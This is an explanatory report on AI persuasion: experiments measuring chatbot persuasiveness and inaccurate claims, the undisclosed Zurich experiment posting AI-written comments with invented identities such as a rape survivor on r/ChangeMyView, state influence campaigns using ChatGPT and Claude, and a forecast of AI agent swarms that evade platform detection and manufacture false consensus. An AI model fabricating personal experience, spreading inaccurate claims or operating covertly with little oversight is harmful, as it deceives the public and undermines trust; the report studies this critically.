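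| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made roughly ten inaccurate claims in a typical conversation when given the information prompt, and about two otherwise. Grok-3 made the most claims, and more than half of them were inaccurate, but it was not the most persuasive model.

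Of the two training methods, selecting responses with a reward model made the open models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.9 points but did not reliably make the models more persuasive.

The models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from false claims. In one test, when the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 points, but the persuasive effect did not rise (−0.73 points, P = 0.157). *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, offers a possible explanation. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and start adding weaker material.

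To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation, the team used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate overall.

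Checking claims in this way would probably miss the main falsehood in the farmer's statement, which is that she has grown barley for thirty-one years. A fact-checker can look up what a carbon tax would cost a household, but an unnamed woman's work history is hard to disprove.

### Conversations and single messages

People usually come across persona text in a post or comment rather than in a conversation, so Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants only read a 200-word message. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them by 3.6 points more.

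The advantage of conversation did not clearly last. When the team contacted people again a month later, the effect of a GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2), and the effect of the message from 6.1 to 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5). Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that over a third of the conversation's effect remained, but about half of the message's effect remained too. The intervals are wide enough that conversation may have kept an advantage of a point or so, but a one-minute message may have nearly as much lasting effect as a nine-minute conversation. The farmer's statement is about a quarter as long as the messages in the study, so its effect could well be smaller.

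### Telling a model to take a side

All the persuading models in these experiments had instructions to argue for a particular position. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens without such instructions, since a model might still influence people through the political leanings it acquired in training.

In one study, all 41 models given questions from a large American election survey fell on the Democratic side of the scale. The study also compared base and post-trained versions of three models. The base versions were mostly near the centre, while the post-trained ones gave answers much closer to those of strong Democrats. This fits Kang and colleagues' argument that post-training makes models sound more liberal.

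The researchers then asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Some participants chatted with a model for three minutes before answering, while others answered without a chat. The researchers instructed some of the models to argue the conservative or the liberal side. They gave the other models no such instructions, but had chosen them because they leaned one way or the other on the topic.

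Models without instructions had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the team had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Telling a model to argue a side raised its effect by 10.6 points over its default behaviour (odds ratio 3.36, range 2.46 to 4.61).

Aldahoul and colleagues' figure of 10.6 is not comparable to the 10.60 points for Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt. Aldahoul and colleagues compared people whose model leaned or argued one way with people whose model leaned or argued the other way, so their figure combines movement in both directions. They also recorded a choice between support and opposition rather than a position on a scale.

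A model's left-leaning answers to a questionnaire are therefore poor evidence that it moves its users to the left. But Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge that a single three-minute chat cannot show what happens to someone who consults the same assistant every day for a year. They also found that people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party. They had predicted no difference, and they want the result replicated before relying on it.

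A persona prompt that includes a political commitment also tells the model which side to take. If a prompt says that a farmer supports a tax, that instruction may therefore affect readers' opinions much more than the model's own leanings do.

### Results with newer models

Chen and colleagues reused the information prompt in their August 2025 experiment, with less success. On immigration, it raised the share of people on the model's side by 19.6 points, compared with 21.0 for a plain request to persuade. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 did slightly better with the information prompt, but the differences could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 did clearly worse with it, at 12.7 points instead of 17.1.

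The difference has several possible explanations. Newer models may already use plenty of facts when simply asked to persuade. Chen and colleagues also used two familiar American issues, and participants may already have heard the main facts about them, while Hackenburg and colleagues used hundreds of British issues. Whatever the reason, the best way to prompt a model may vary from one model to the next.

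The 2026 study of AI systems and expert debaters included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All its AI persuaders used the information strategy, so it does not show whether a plain request to persuade would have worked equally well.

### Small models and misuse

Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so people can use it without the kind of account that the developer of a commercial model can monitor and close if it looks suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems, which could help people promote extreme ideologies or stir up unrest abroad.

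However, the small model needed a much larger one to become more persuasive. The reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o, a commercial model, and had been trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The experiment shows that a small model can write drafts good enough to choose from, but not that the whole system could run on a laptop.

The conversations may be harder to obtain than the computing power. The team has kept its raw logs private to protect participants. Simulated people would be much cheaper, and some researchers already use them to train persuasive models, as in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). But *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that models with an ordinary prompt did not change their beliefs during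 a conversation as people do. They scored 64 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference. A simulation that explicitly tracked its beliefs scored 81, so this obstacle may not last.

Many campaigns would not need a specially trained model. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the four commercial models never refused to argue the assigned side. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, without special training, was also more persuasive than the small Llama model with its reward model. A small open model probably appeals to people with bad intentions mainly because no company can see how they use it.

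When the main study came out in December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale. Like the researchers who studied petitions, it doubted that people would talk to such systems for long outside a paid study. Invented commenters don't need long conversations, because readers only have to see a short post. The undisclosed Reddit experiment also ranked candidate comments before posting them, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested selection only in conversations, where it could help with each reply. We don't know how much selection would add to a single 50-word comment.

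## The undisclosed experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta" (∆). The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated text, and the researchers did not tell its moderators or members about the experiment. Many of the comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

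### Accounts, conditions and candidate replies

Neither the university nor the moderators have named the researchers, and their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), has no authors on it. It describes three conditions, to which the researchers assigned posts at random:

- In the generic condition, the models writing the reply saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's earlier contributions to Reddit and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models writing the reply received these guesses along with the post.
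- In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o with further training on comments that had won deltas in the past.

For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another language model compared them in a knockout tournament, apparently using its general knowledge of what is persuasive, and a researcher read the winner before it was posted. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study played a similar role to the judging model, but it was trained on how people's opinions changed.

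The researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from other members (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The other 13 continued to post a combined 10 to 15 comments a day, roughly, on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day.

The draft reports that members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the accounts passed as human, since Reddit had already caught most of them. Members may also have kept their suspicions to themselves. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure people that discussing the fake accounts would not break one of the forum's rules. Still, 13 accounts posted persona text for months in a busy, moderated forum.

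### What the deltas measure

The table shows how often comments won a delta.

| Source of comment | Share winning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The one-point gap between personalised and generic comments could easily be due to chance, and controlled experiments have also found little benefit from personalisation. The model trained on successful comments did worst, which resembles Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that training on successful conversations barely made models more persuasive.

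A delta rate of 17% can't be read as a persuasive effect of 17 points, because the researchers had no control group of posters who received no AI reply and did not ask anyone to rate an opinion before and after. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of arguments on the forum, distinguishes between people who abandon their original view, people who modify it, and people who concede that a reply makes good points without fully changing their minds. All three may award a delta. In a discussion that the Zurich draft reproduces, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects awarded a delta because a commenter raised factors they had ignored. A delta also doesn't show whether a change of view lasted, or whether the thread changed the opinions of people who read it without posting.

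The comparison with human members is less reliable than the comparison between conditions, because the researchers did not randomise whether a post got an AI reply or a human one. Human members choose which posts to answer, and some write only a line or two, whereas every AI comment was chosen from 16 candidates. The comparison also requires assuming that other members were not using AI themselves, as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out.

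Missing posts may also have inflated the rates in the table. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478 because the rest were no longer on the forum, and people who found a reply convincing may have been more likely to leave their posts up. The Decoder reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7%, about half the average of the three AI conditions. That is still well above 3%, and the total may include comments from shadow-banned accounts, which had little chance of earning deltas. The AI comments probably did earn deltas more often than the typical human comment, but the draft's claim that they did so three to six times as often is shaky.

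### Disclosure and withdrawal

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished posting, and asked to tell the forum's members about the study. The moderators instead filed an ethics complaint with the university. On 26 April they published an announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that listed the 13 surviving accounts so that members could look up what those accounts had written. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked.

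Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company banned all the accounts and prepared legal demands against the university and the team.

The draft states that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did not fully comply with the rules. According to the CMV Mod Team, they also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee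 again.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, because the risks were minimal and the insights important. Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish, and the public link to their draft stopped working. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy it had saved. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. One of the researchers told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

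No full paper will follow, so outsiders will probably never be able to check the delta rates properly. But they can read the comments, because Reddit later let the moderators release an archive.

### Invented experience in the comments

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 comments from the archive (median length 226 words) for two uses of identity. "Adoption" is a first-person claim to an identity, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor of abuse. "Targeting" is a reference to the identity of the person the comment addresses. They found adoption in 42.9% of comments, targeting in 46.1%, and at least one of the two in 67.2%.

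The last figure is probably the least useful, though it is the most striking. In the examples Jaidka and Ahmed give, the words marked as targeting include "Teenagers" and "Abrahamic faiths", which are groups under discussion and not necessarily the poster's own. A human arguing about mental health or religion could easily mention such groups without thinking about the poster's identity. The 42.9% figure is closer to a count of persona text.

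They also recorded what each comment offered as a reason to trust it. Personal experience appeared in 64.7% of comments and formal qualifications in only 3.9%. The figure for personal experience is higher than the one for adopted identities because someone can claim experience without claiming an identity, for example by saying that they have watched a policy fail. The researchers said that they wrote none of the comments themselves, so if the coding is right, nearly two thirds of the comments relied at least partly on experiences that nobody posting them had had.

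Some of the invented experiences were very personal. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that described being raped at 15 by a 22-year-old woman, and cited this in agreeing that male victims' experiences should not crowd out women's. Another account wrote as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third as an employee of a domestic violence shelter. Each persona appeared to have unusual authority on its subject, and other members had no practical way to check its claims.

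Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43.8% of comments used a vivid or recent case as evidence of how common something is. When the case was invented, the comment gave readers false information about the world as well as about the writer.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, coded the comments one at a time using written definitions of the categories, and had to copy out the words that justified each label. For identity, the researchers checked 50 comments that the model had marked and 50 that it had not, and found no systematic errors. For the kinds of authority, including personal experience, they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme on similar material. They tested the labels for faulty reasoning most thoroughly, although those for identity and experience matter most here. Two people judged 400 cases of faulty-reasoning labels, and the model agreed with them about 95% of the time. But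 the researchers had revised the model's instructions using the same cases, so they treat this figure as the upper limit of its accuracy.

Jaidka and Ahmed compared the AI comments with human comments from earlier studies of the same forum. Most human counterarguments there make no claim to authority, and those that do appeal to personal experience more often than to outside sources. The AI comments used both much more, and cited outside sources (74.8%) more often than experience. Of the AI comments, 93.3% expressed disagreement and 72.6% expressed some form of agreement or concession, whereas human commenters used the two about equally. None of the human comments came from the threads where the AI accounts posted, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within those threads is still needed. Length may also explain part of the difference, because a 226-word comment has more room than a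 two-line reply for a statistic, a concession and an anecdote.

The archive doesn't record which model wrote a comment or which condition it belonged to, so nobody outside the team can tell what produced most of the invented identities. The community-aligned model was trained on comments by real people, many of whom presumably described their own lives, and it may have reproduced phrases such as "as a nurse". Or the personalised condition may have produced most of the invented identities by matching the speaker to the poster.

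The archive also differs from the sample used to calculate the delta rates. It covers 1,515 threads, more than the 1,061 posts in the draft. Reddit had presumably shadow-banned about 20 of its 33 accounts, so other members may never have seen some of the comments.

Even with full labels, the experiment could not have shown whether a false identity makes a comment more persuasive, because the researchers did not vary identity alone. Comments with an invented speaker also differed from the others in topic, argument and probably length.

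### The dispute over consent

The researchers mainly argued that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. In a statement that Ho quotes, they said that studies with consent cannot simulate how people react when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, as would be the case with real bad actors. They added that they had chosen a forum where people ask for counterarguments, had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and had contributed a negligible share of the discussion. Outside researchers also have few other ways to run experiments on large platforms, as Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments*.

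Critics objected first to the lack of consent. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified in research of high social value, but that consent is fundamental to ethical research because it underpins respect for persons. Members of r/ChangeMyView had agreed to argue with strangers, but not to let a model profile them from their old posts. The model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

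The second objection concerned the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could do its job if they didn't. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, said the experiment had left him feeling violated, though he thought the researchers meant well. A loss of trust harms everyone who uses the forum, including people who never saw an AI comment, so carefully checking each comment could not have prevented it.

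Realism is a reasonable argument for hiding that a model wrote the comments, but it doesn't justify letting the model claim to have been raped. The researchers could have rejected every candidate reply that claimed personal experience. They read each comment before posting it, so they saw the fabricated trauma and let it through. The fabrications also gained them very little, because their design could not measure what the false identities added. The moderators would have refused permission for the experiment, but that isn't a good reason not to ask them.

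There were other ways to study the question. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, which deceives no members but can't capture their live reactions. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers posted on Reddit from accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots, though they acknowledged that some people may not have looked at the profiles. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes software that inserts researchers' posts into the Reddit page a participant sees and keeps the participant's replies from reaching the site. This protects the forum but still deceives the participant, who believes the votes and comments are real.

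A later experiment partly supports the Zurich team's view that artificial studies can mislead. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a two-way policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The more realistic test made AI look much less persuasive. But people on r/ChangeMyView had asked for someone to argue with them, so they were more like the participants in the open conversation than those with the stealthy chatbot.

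## Covert campaigns that used AI personas, and the forecast of false consensus

The Zurich researchers eventually told the forum's moderators what they had done, but people who run covert influence campaigns don't disclose them. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from the companies whose models the operators used. Those companies can see what the operators asked for and can often trace where the text ended up, but they can rarely tell whether it changed anyone's mind.

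How much a campaign publishes, how many people it reaches and how many it persuades are easy to confuse. A campaign can publish thousands of comments that almost nobody reads, and an article with many readers may persuade none of them.

### Invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one campaign from Iran and one from Russia. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names at about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 and became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

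Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to refine the articles and draft the emails offering them to editors. A person or another program presumably wrote the first drafts of the articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments about the war. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm acting for a client, but could not identify the firm.

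One of the invented journalists was Ervin B. Hoskins, whose biography called him an American freelance writer. He had accounts on several social networks. X's information about his account showed that it connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's information placed him in Iran. Either detail would have given an editor good reason to question his biography.

The number of editors who were fooled is probably well below the total of almost 100 articles. One of the personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site that does not review such posts before publication. Posting there requires only an account, while an accepted pitch means that an editor believed in the writer or at least did not check. The total also includes syndicated articles, which one outlet republishes from another.

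### A think tank with real employees

The Russian campaign, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It also interfered in domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. The campaign centred on a think tank called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the think tank presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its apparent leader, Mia Clark, was invented, but it employed real people in Latin America. OpenAI believes that these employees produced most of the think tank's material in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians.

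The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to write anything for the public. Some of the reports dealt with pay, hiring and firing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI concluded from these that the operators probably controlled the think tank.

The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and they spread fake audio recordings. In one recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water to La Paz.

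The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Peru that month, posing as Lima's education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory still divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

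Persona text played only a small part in the campaign. Much of the published material was honest work by real people, and the deception was about who paid for the research and why.

### An institute with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel and publishes an index of national sovereignty that favors Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told the model to remove any sign that they were Russian speakers. Some posts appeared on accounts with the institute's name, and others on accounts that looked like ordinary people's but did little except share its articles.

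The model also wrote replies to real Substack users, usually with a request to follow the institute. It wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government.

The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes under the wrong author's name. An article on migration policy appeared as the work of an Australian professor of food science. One report called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call that government the traffic-light coalition after the colours of its three parties, so the text was probably machine-translated from Russian or a related language.

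The institute listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it also listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. A famous name brings a reputation that an invented expert would need years to build, but the real person can publicly deny any involvement. Meta, which took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also invented authors and tried to place fake papers under their names on real academic websites.

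OpenAI began its investigation with the AI-generated posts, which led it to the website. It did not establish who runs the institute. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed press coverage of the findings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute.

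### The cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, highlights two of the cases. Propagandists working for the Iranian state had Claude write a doctrine to guide their campaigns, and also used Claude in planning the funeral of the country's Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to mass-produce articles.

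Neither use requires an invented speaker, since a doctrine is a planning document and an editor can publish propaganda under a real name. It is also unclear how much the model added. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the harm a user does with AI beyond what they could have done without it, and looks for it in an operation's speed, scale and depth. A professional propagandist could already write propaganda, so the uplift in that case may have been mostly speed.

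### Comments from invented residents

The closest real equivalents of the barley farmer's statement are short comments from people who claim to live in the place they discuss. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a campaign, probably linked to Iran, whose operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian to write batches of comments in English and Spanish about politics in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Accounts posing as local residents then posted the comments on X. The campaign had continued after OpenAI banned accounts belonging to it the previous August.

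In June 2026, OpenAI reported on accounts, probably from China, that had generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices for ordinary families. OpenAI found no sign that the accounts had shifted opinion. Americans were already arguing about data centres, and some no doubt made the same complaint under their own names.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a different use of such personas, in which accounts posing as Americans and as Chinese immigrants encouraged an influencer to keep making content that criticised the United States. The comments could succeed by pleasing the influencer, who already had an audience, even if they persuaded no one else.

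A much larger network was active in the 2024 American elections. Clemson University researchers report in *Digital yard signs* that they found at least 686 accounts, which had made more than 130,000 posts. The accounts commented on the presidential election, at least five Senate races and one House race. They posted only replies to real users, which guaranteed a few views with little effort, but they received few likes or reposts. The title fits because a yard sign doesn't argue for a candidate but shows people passing by that somebody who lives there supports one.

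### Output, reach and changed opinion

OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. The rating rises as content spreads to other platforms, then to the news media and the statements of public figures. The table compares OpenAI's ratings for the August and October cases.

| Campaign | Output | Observed reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian comments | Batches of social media comments | Little engagement | 2 |
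| Burke Institute | Posts on five platforms and a website | Few views for typical posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of the Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Iranian articles | Almost 100 articles | Often few comments or shares | 4 |
| Social Research Center | Research, fake documents and fake audio | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The Russian campaign was the first that OpenAI rated as high as 5. Most campaigns it tracks get a 1 or a 2.

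The scale measures how far content travels, not how many people it reaches or persuades, so an article that hardly anyone reads in a small news outlet can earn a higher rating than a popular Telegram channel. This is why the Iranian articles could score 4 with so little reaction. The Bolivian government's denial of the water rumour shows that officials took it seriously, but not how many people in La Paz believed it.

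Even the evidence of reach can be unreliable. The Russian operators took credit in their internal reports for events they had nothing to do with, perhaps to impress their readers. In October 2024, OpenAI rated an earlier Russian campaign a 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI (2025) explains that these partnerships were probably fictional, as VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers had shown. The same campaign claimed about 255,000 views for 50 videos on its YouTube channel, an average of 5,100 each, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them.

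None of these reports measures changed opinion, since a company that examines its own users' prompts has no control group.

Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren (2025) is one of the few studies to compare a campaign before and after it adopted AI, in this case a propaganda site with ties to Russia. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that AI tools can increase the output of propaganda without making it less credible. The study is useful because it examines a real campaign rather than a laboratory imitation. But the operators may have changed other things when they adopted AI, such as their staff or budget, and a site that publishes more does not necessarily gain more readers.

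### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues expect something quite different from the campaigns exposed so far. Their article, which appeared in *Science* in January 2026, has 22 authors from fields including computer science, psychology and political science. It warns of malicious swarms of AI agents, meaning programs that use a language model to act with little supervision. By their definition, the agents in a swarm:

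- keep persistent identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying what they write
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen
- need little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms

None of the campaigns above clearly fits this definition. In the cases OpenAI describes, people decided what to write and used the model as a tool.

The argument about false consensus is roughly as follows. Agents can coordinate and maintain believable identities for a long time, so a swarm of them can surround people with voices that seem to agree independently. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, so they move towards the apparent majority. Platforms fail to notice the swarm, or have too little reason to remove it, so it can continue for months, and the false consensus may eventually become partly real.

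Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional and think much depends on whether platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They also mention trends that could help, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. The argument still requires every premise to be true, and the evidence for those premises is uneven.

### Can agents keep an identity and coordinate?

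Keeping up an identity looks feasible for an AI agent. Ervin B. Hoskins and Mia Clark both had recognisable public identities, though people were managing them. Bang and colleagues found that simulated respondents often contradict themselves when asked the same question again, but an agent that can look up its old posts should do this less. Park and colleagues (2023), whom Schroeder and colleagues cite, gave memories to 25 characters in a simulated town. The characters remembered earlier conversations and used them to plan what to do next.

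There is also evidence that agents can run harmful operations with little supervision, though it comes from hacking. Anthropic reports that in most of its recent cyber cases, AI carried out or directed the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. One group's agents rewrote its malware whenever security products began to detect it.

This may be harder with persuasion. A hacking agent can quickly check whether it has got into a system, but an agent arguing for a carbon tax gets only likes and replies, which are a poor guide to whether anyone has changed their mind. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could test millions of small variations and spread the most successful ones. But it would be selecting for whatever gets a reaction, which might be an insult or a joke. Changing people's opinions is also a different goal from getting them to act, as the petition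 study found.

Some direct experimental evidence shows that language model agents can coordinate. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired up agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters, yet the whole population settled on one name without central control. A committed minority of agents could later switch the population to a different name.

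Agreeing on a name is much simpler than running a campaign, because the agents only have to become alike. In a campaign, a hundred invented farmers would have to support the same tax while sounding like different people. The result also hints that a swarm might drift away from the message it was supposed to spread, since, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, agents could develop their own norms and abandon the ones their designers gave them.

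However, a campaign does not need this spontaneous coordination, because one operator can give every account the same instructions, as people did with simpler bots long before language models. The Clemson researchers found hundreds of accounts promoting the same candidates and causes, so this basic coordination is already routine.

### Do people follow an apparent majority?

Suppose 40 people comment on a carbon tax under a local news story, and ten of them support it. If a campaign adds 60 invented supporters, 70 of the 100 commenters now seem to support it. A reader who took the comments as a rough poll would put support at 70% instead of 25%.

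The reader's mistake is to treat the comments as independent. Schroeder and colleagues connect this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's judgements can be more accurate than an expert's. It works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If n judgements are equally reliable on their own and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

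n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the judgements of 100 people have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they read the same newspapers, they are worth about nine independent judgements. If one operator decides what all 100 accounts say, the correlation is 1, and they are worth a single judgement. They may be worth less, since the operator may not believe what the accounts say.

People have good reason not to follow a false consensus if they recognise it, but they may follow one they don't recognise. Centola and colleagues (2018), whom Schroeder and colleagues also cite, had groups agree on a name for a face in a photograph, then added participants who insisted on a different name. When the added participants made up about a quarter of a group, the rest usually switched to the new name.

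The participants in this experiment earned money by matching each other and had no reason to prefer one name over another. A farmer who thinks a carbon tax would ruin her has a strong reason to keep opposing it, however many strangers support it. The experiment shows that a determined minority can change a convention, but it is much weaker evidence that one can change political beliefs.

Some persuasion research is evidence against this forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues found no average benefit from having models emphasise other people's agreement, but their participants read about a majority rather than seeing one.

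The best evidence from a real campaign comes from the 2016 American election, when people at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran large numbers of fake Twitter accounts. Eady and colleagues (2023) detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Schroeder and colleagues accept this result but attribute it partly to the campaign being run by people, who are expensive and slow to adapt. They add that the agency wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss.

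A swarm would also be present for much longer than a single message in an experiment. Kalla's eight-week test of a stealthy chatbot suggests that persistence alone doesn't achieve much, but it tested only one chatbot. The forecast is about people who spend weeks among many AI personas that agree with one another, and none of the experiments described so far has measured how that affects their opinions.

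False consensus could also do harm without changing anyone's private opinion, and an opinion survey would not detect that harm. The 30 opponents of the tax might stop commenting because they think they are outnumbered. A local politician might read the comments and conclude that voters now support the tax, and regulators who invite public comments face a similar risk. Schroeder and colleagues describe a harsher case, in which a swarm harasses a journalist or campaigner, who mistakes the harassment for spontaneous public anger and withdraws from public life.

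Small discussions are probably the most vulnerable to false consensus. Sixty invented commenters can form a majority under a local news story, but they would go unnoticed in a national debate with hundreds of thousands of participants. Investigators focus most on the largest campaigns, though false consensus may be easier to create elsewhere.

### Would platforms notice?

Platforms often find fake accounts by looking for groups that behave too much alike to be independent, for example by posting the same text at the same time. Schroeder and colleagues argue that language models weaken this method because each account can write in its own style and post on its own schedule. They add that platforms have a financial reason not to search thoroughly, since fake accounts raise the engagement figures that revenue depends on.

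The cases support this only in part, because platforms notice some fake accounts but miss others or find them late. Reddit quickly hid most of the Zurich team's accounts even though every comment was different, but it missed the rest. The Iranian journalists' articles appeared over about 15 months. The Clemson network had been active since March 2024, and outside researchers described it.

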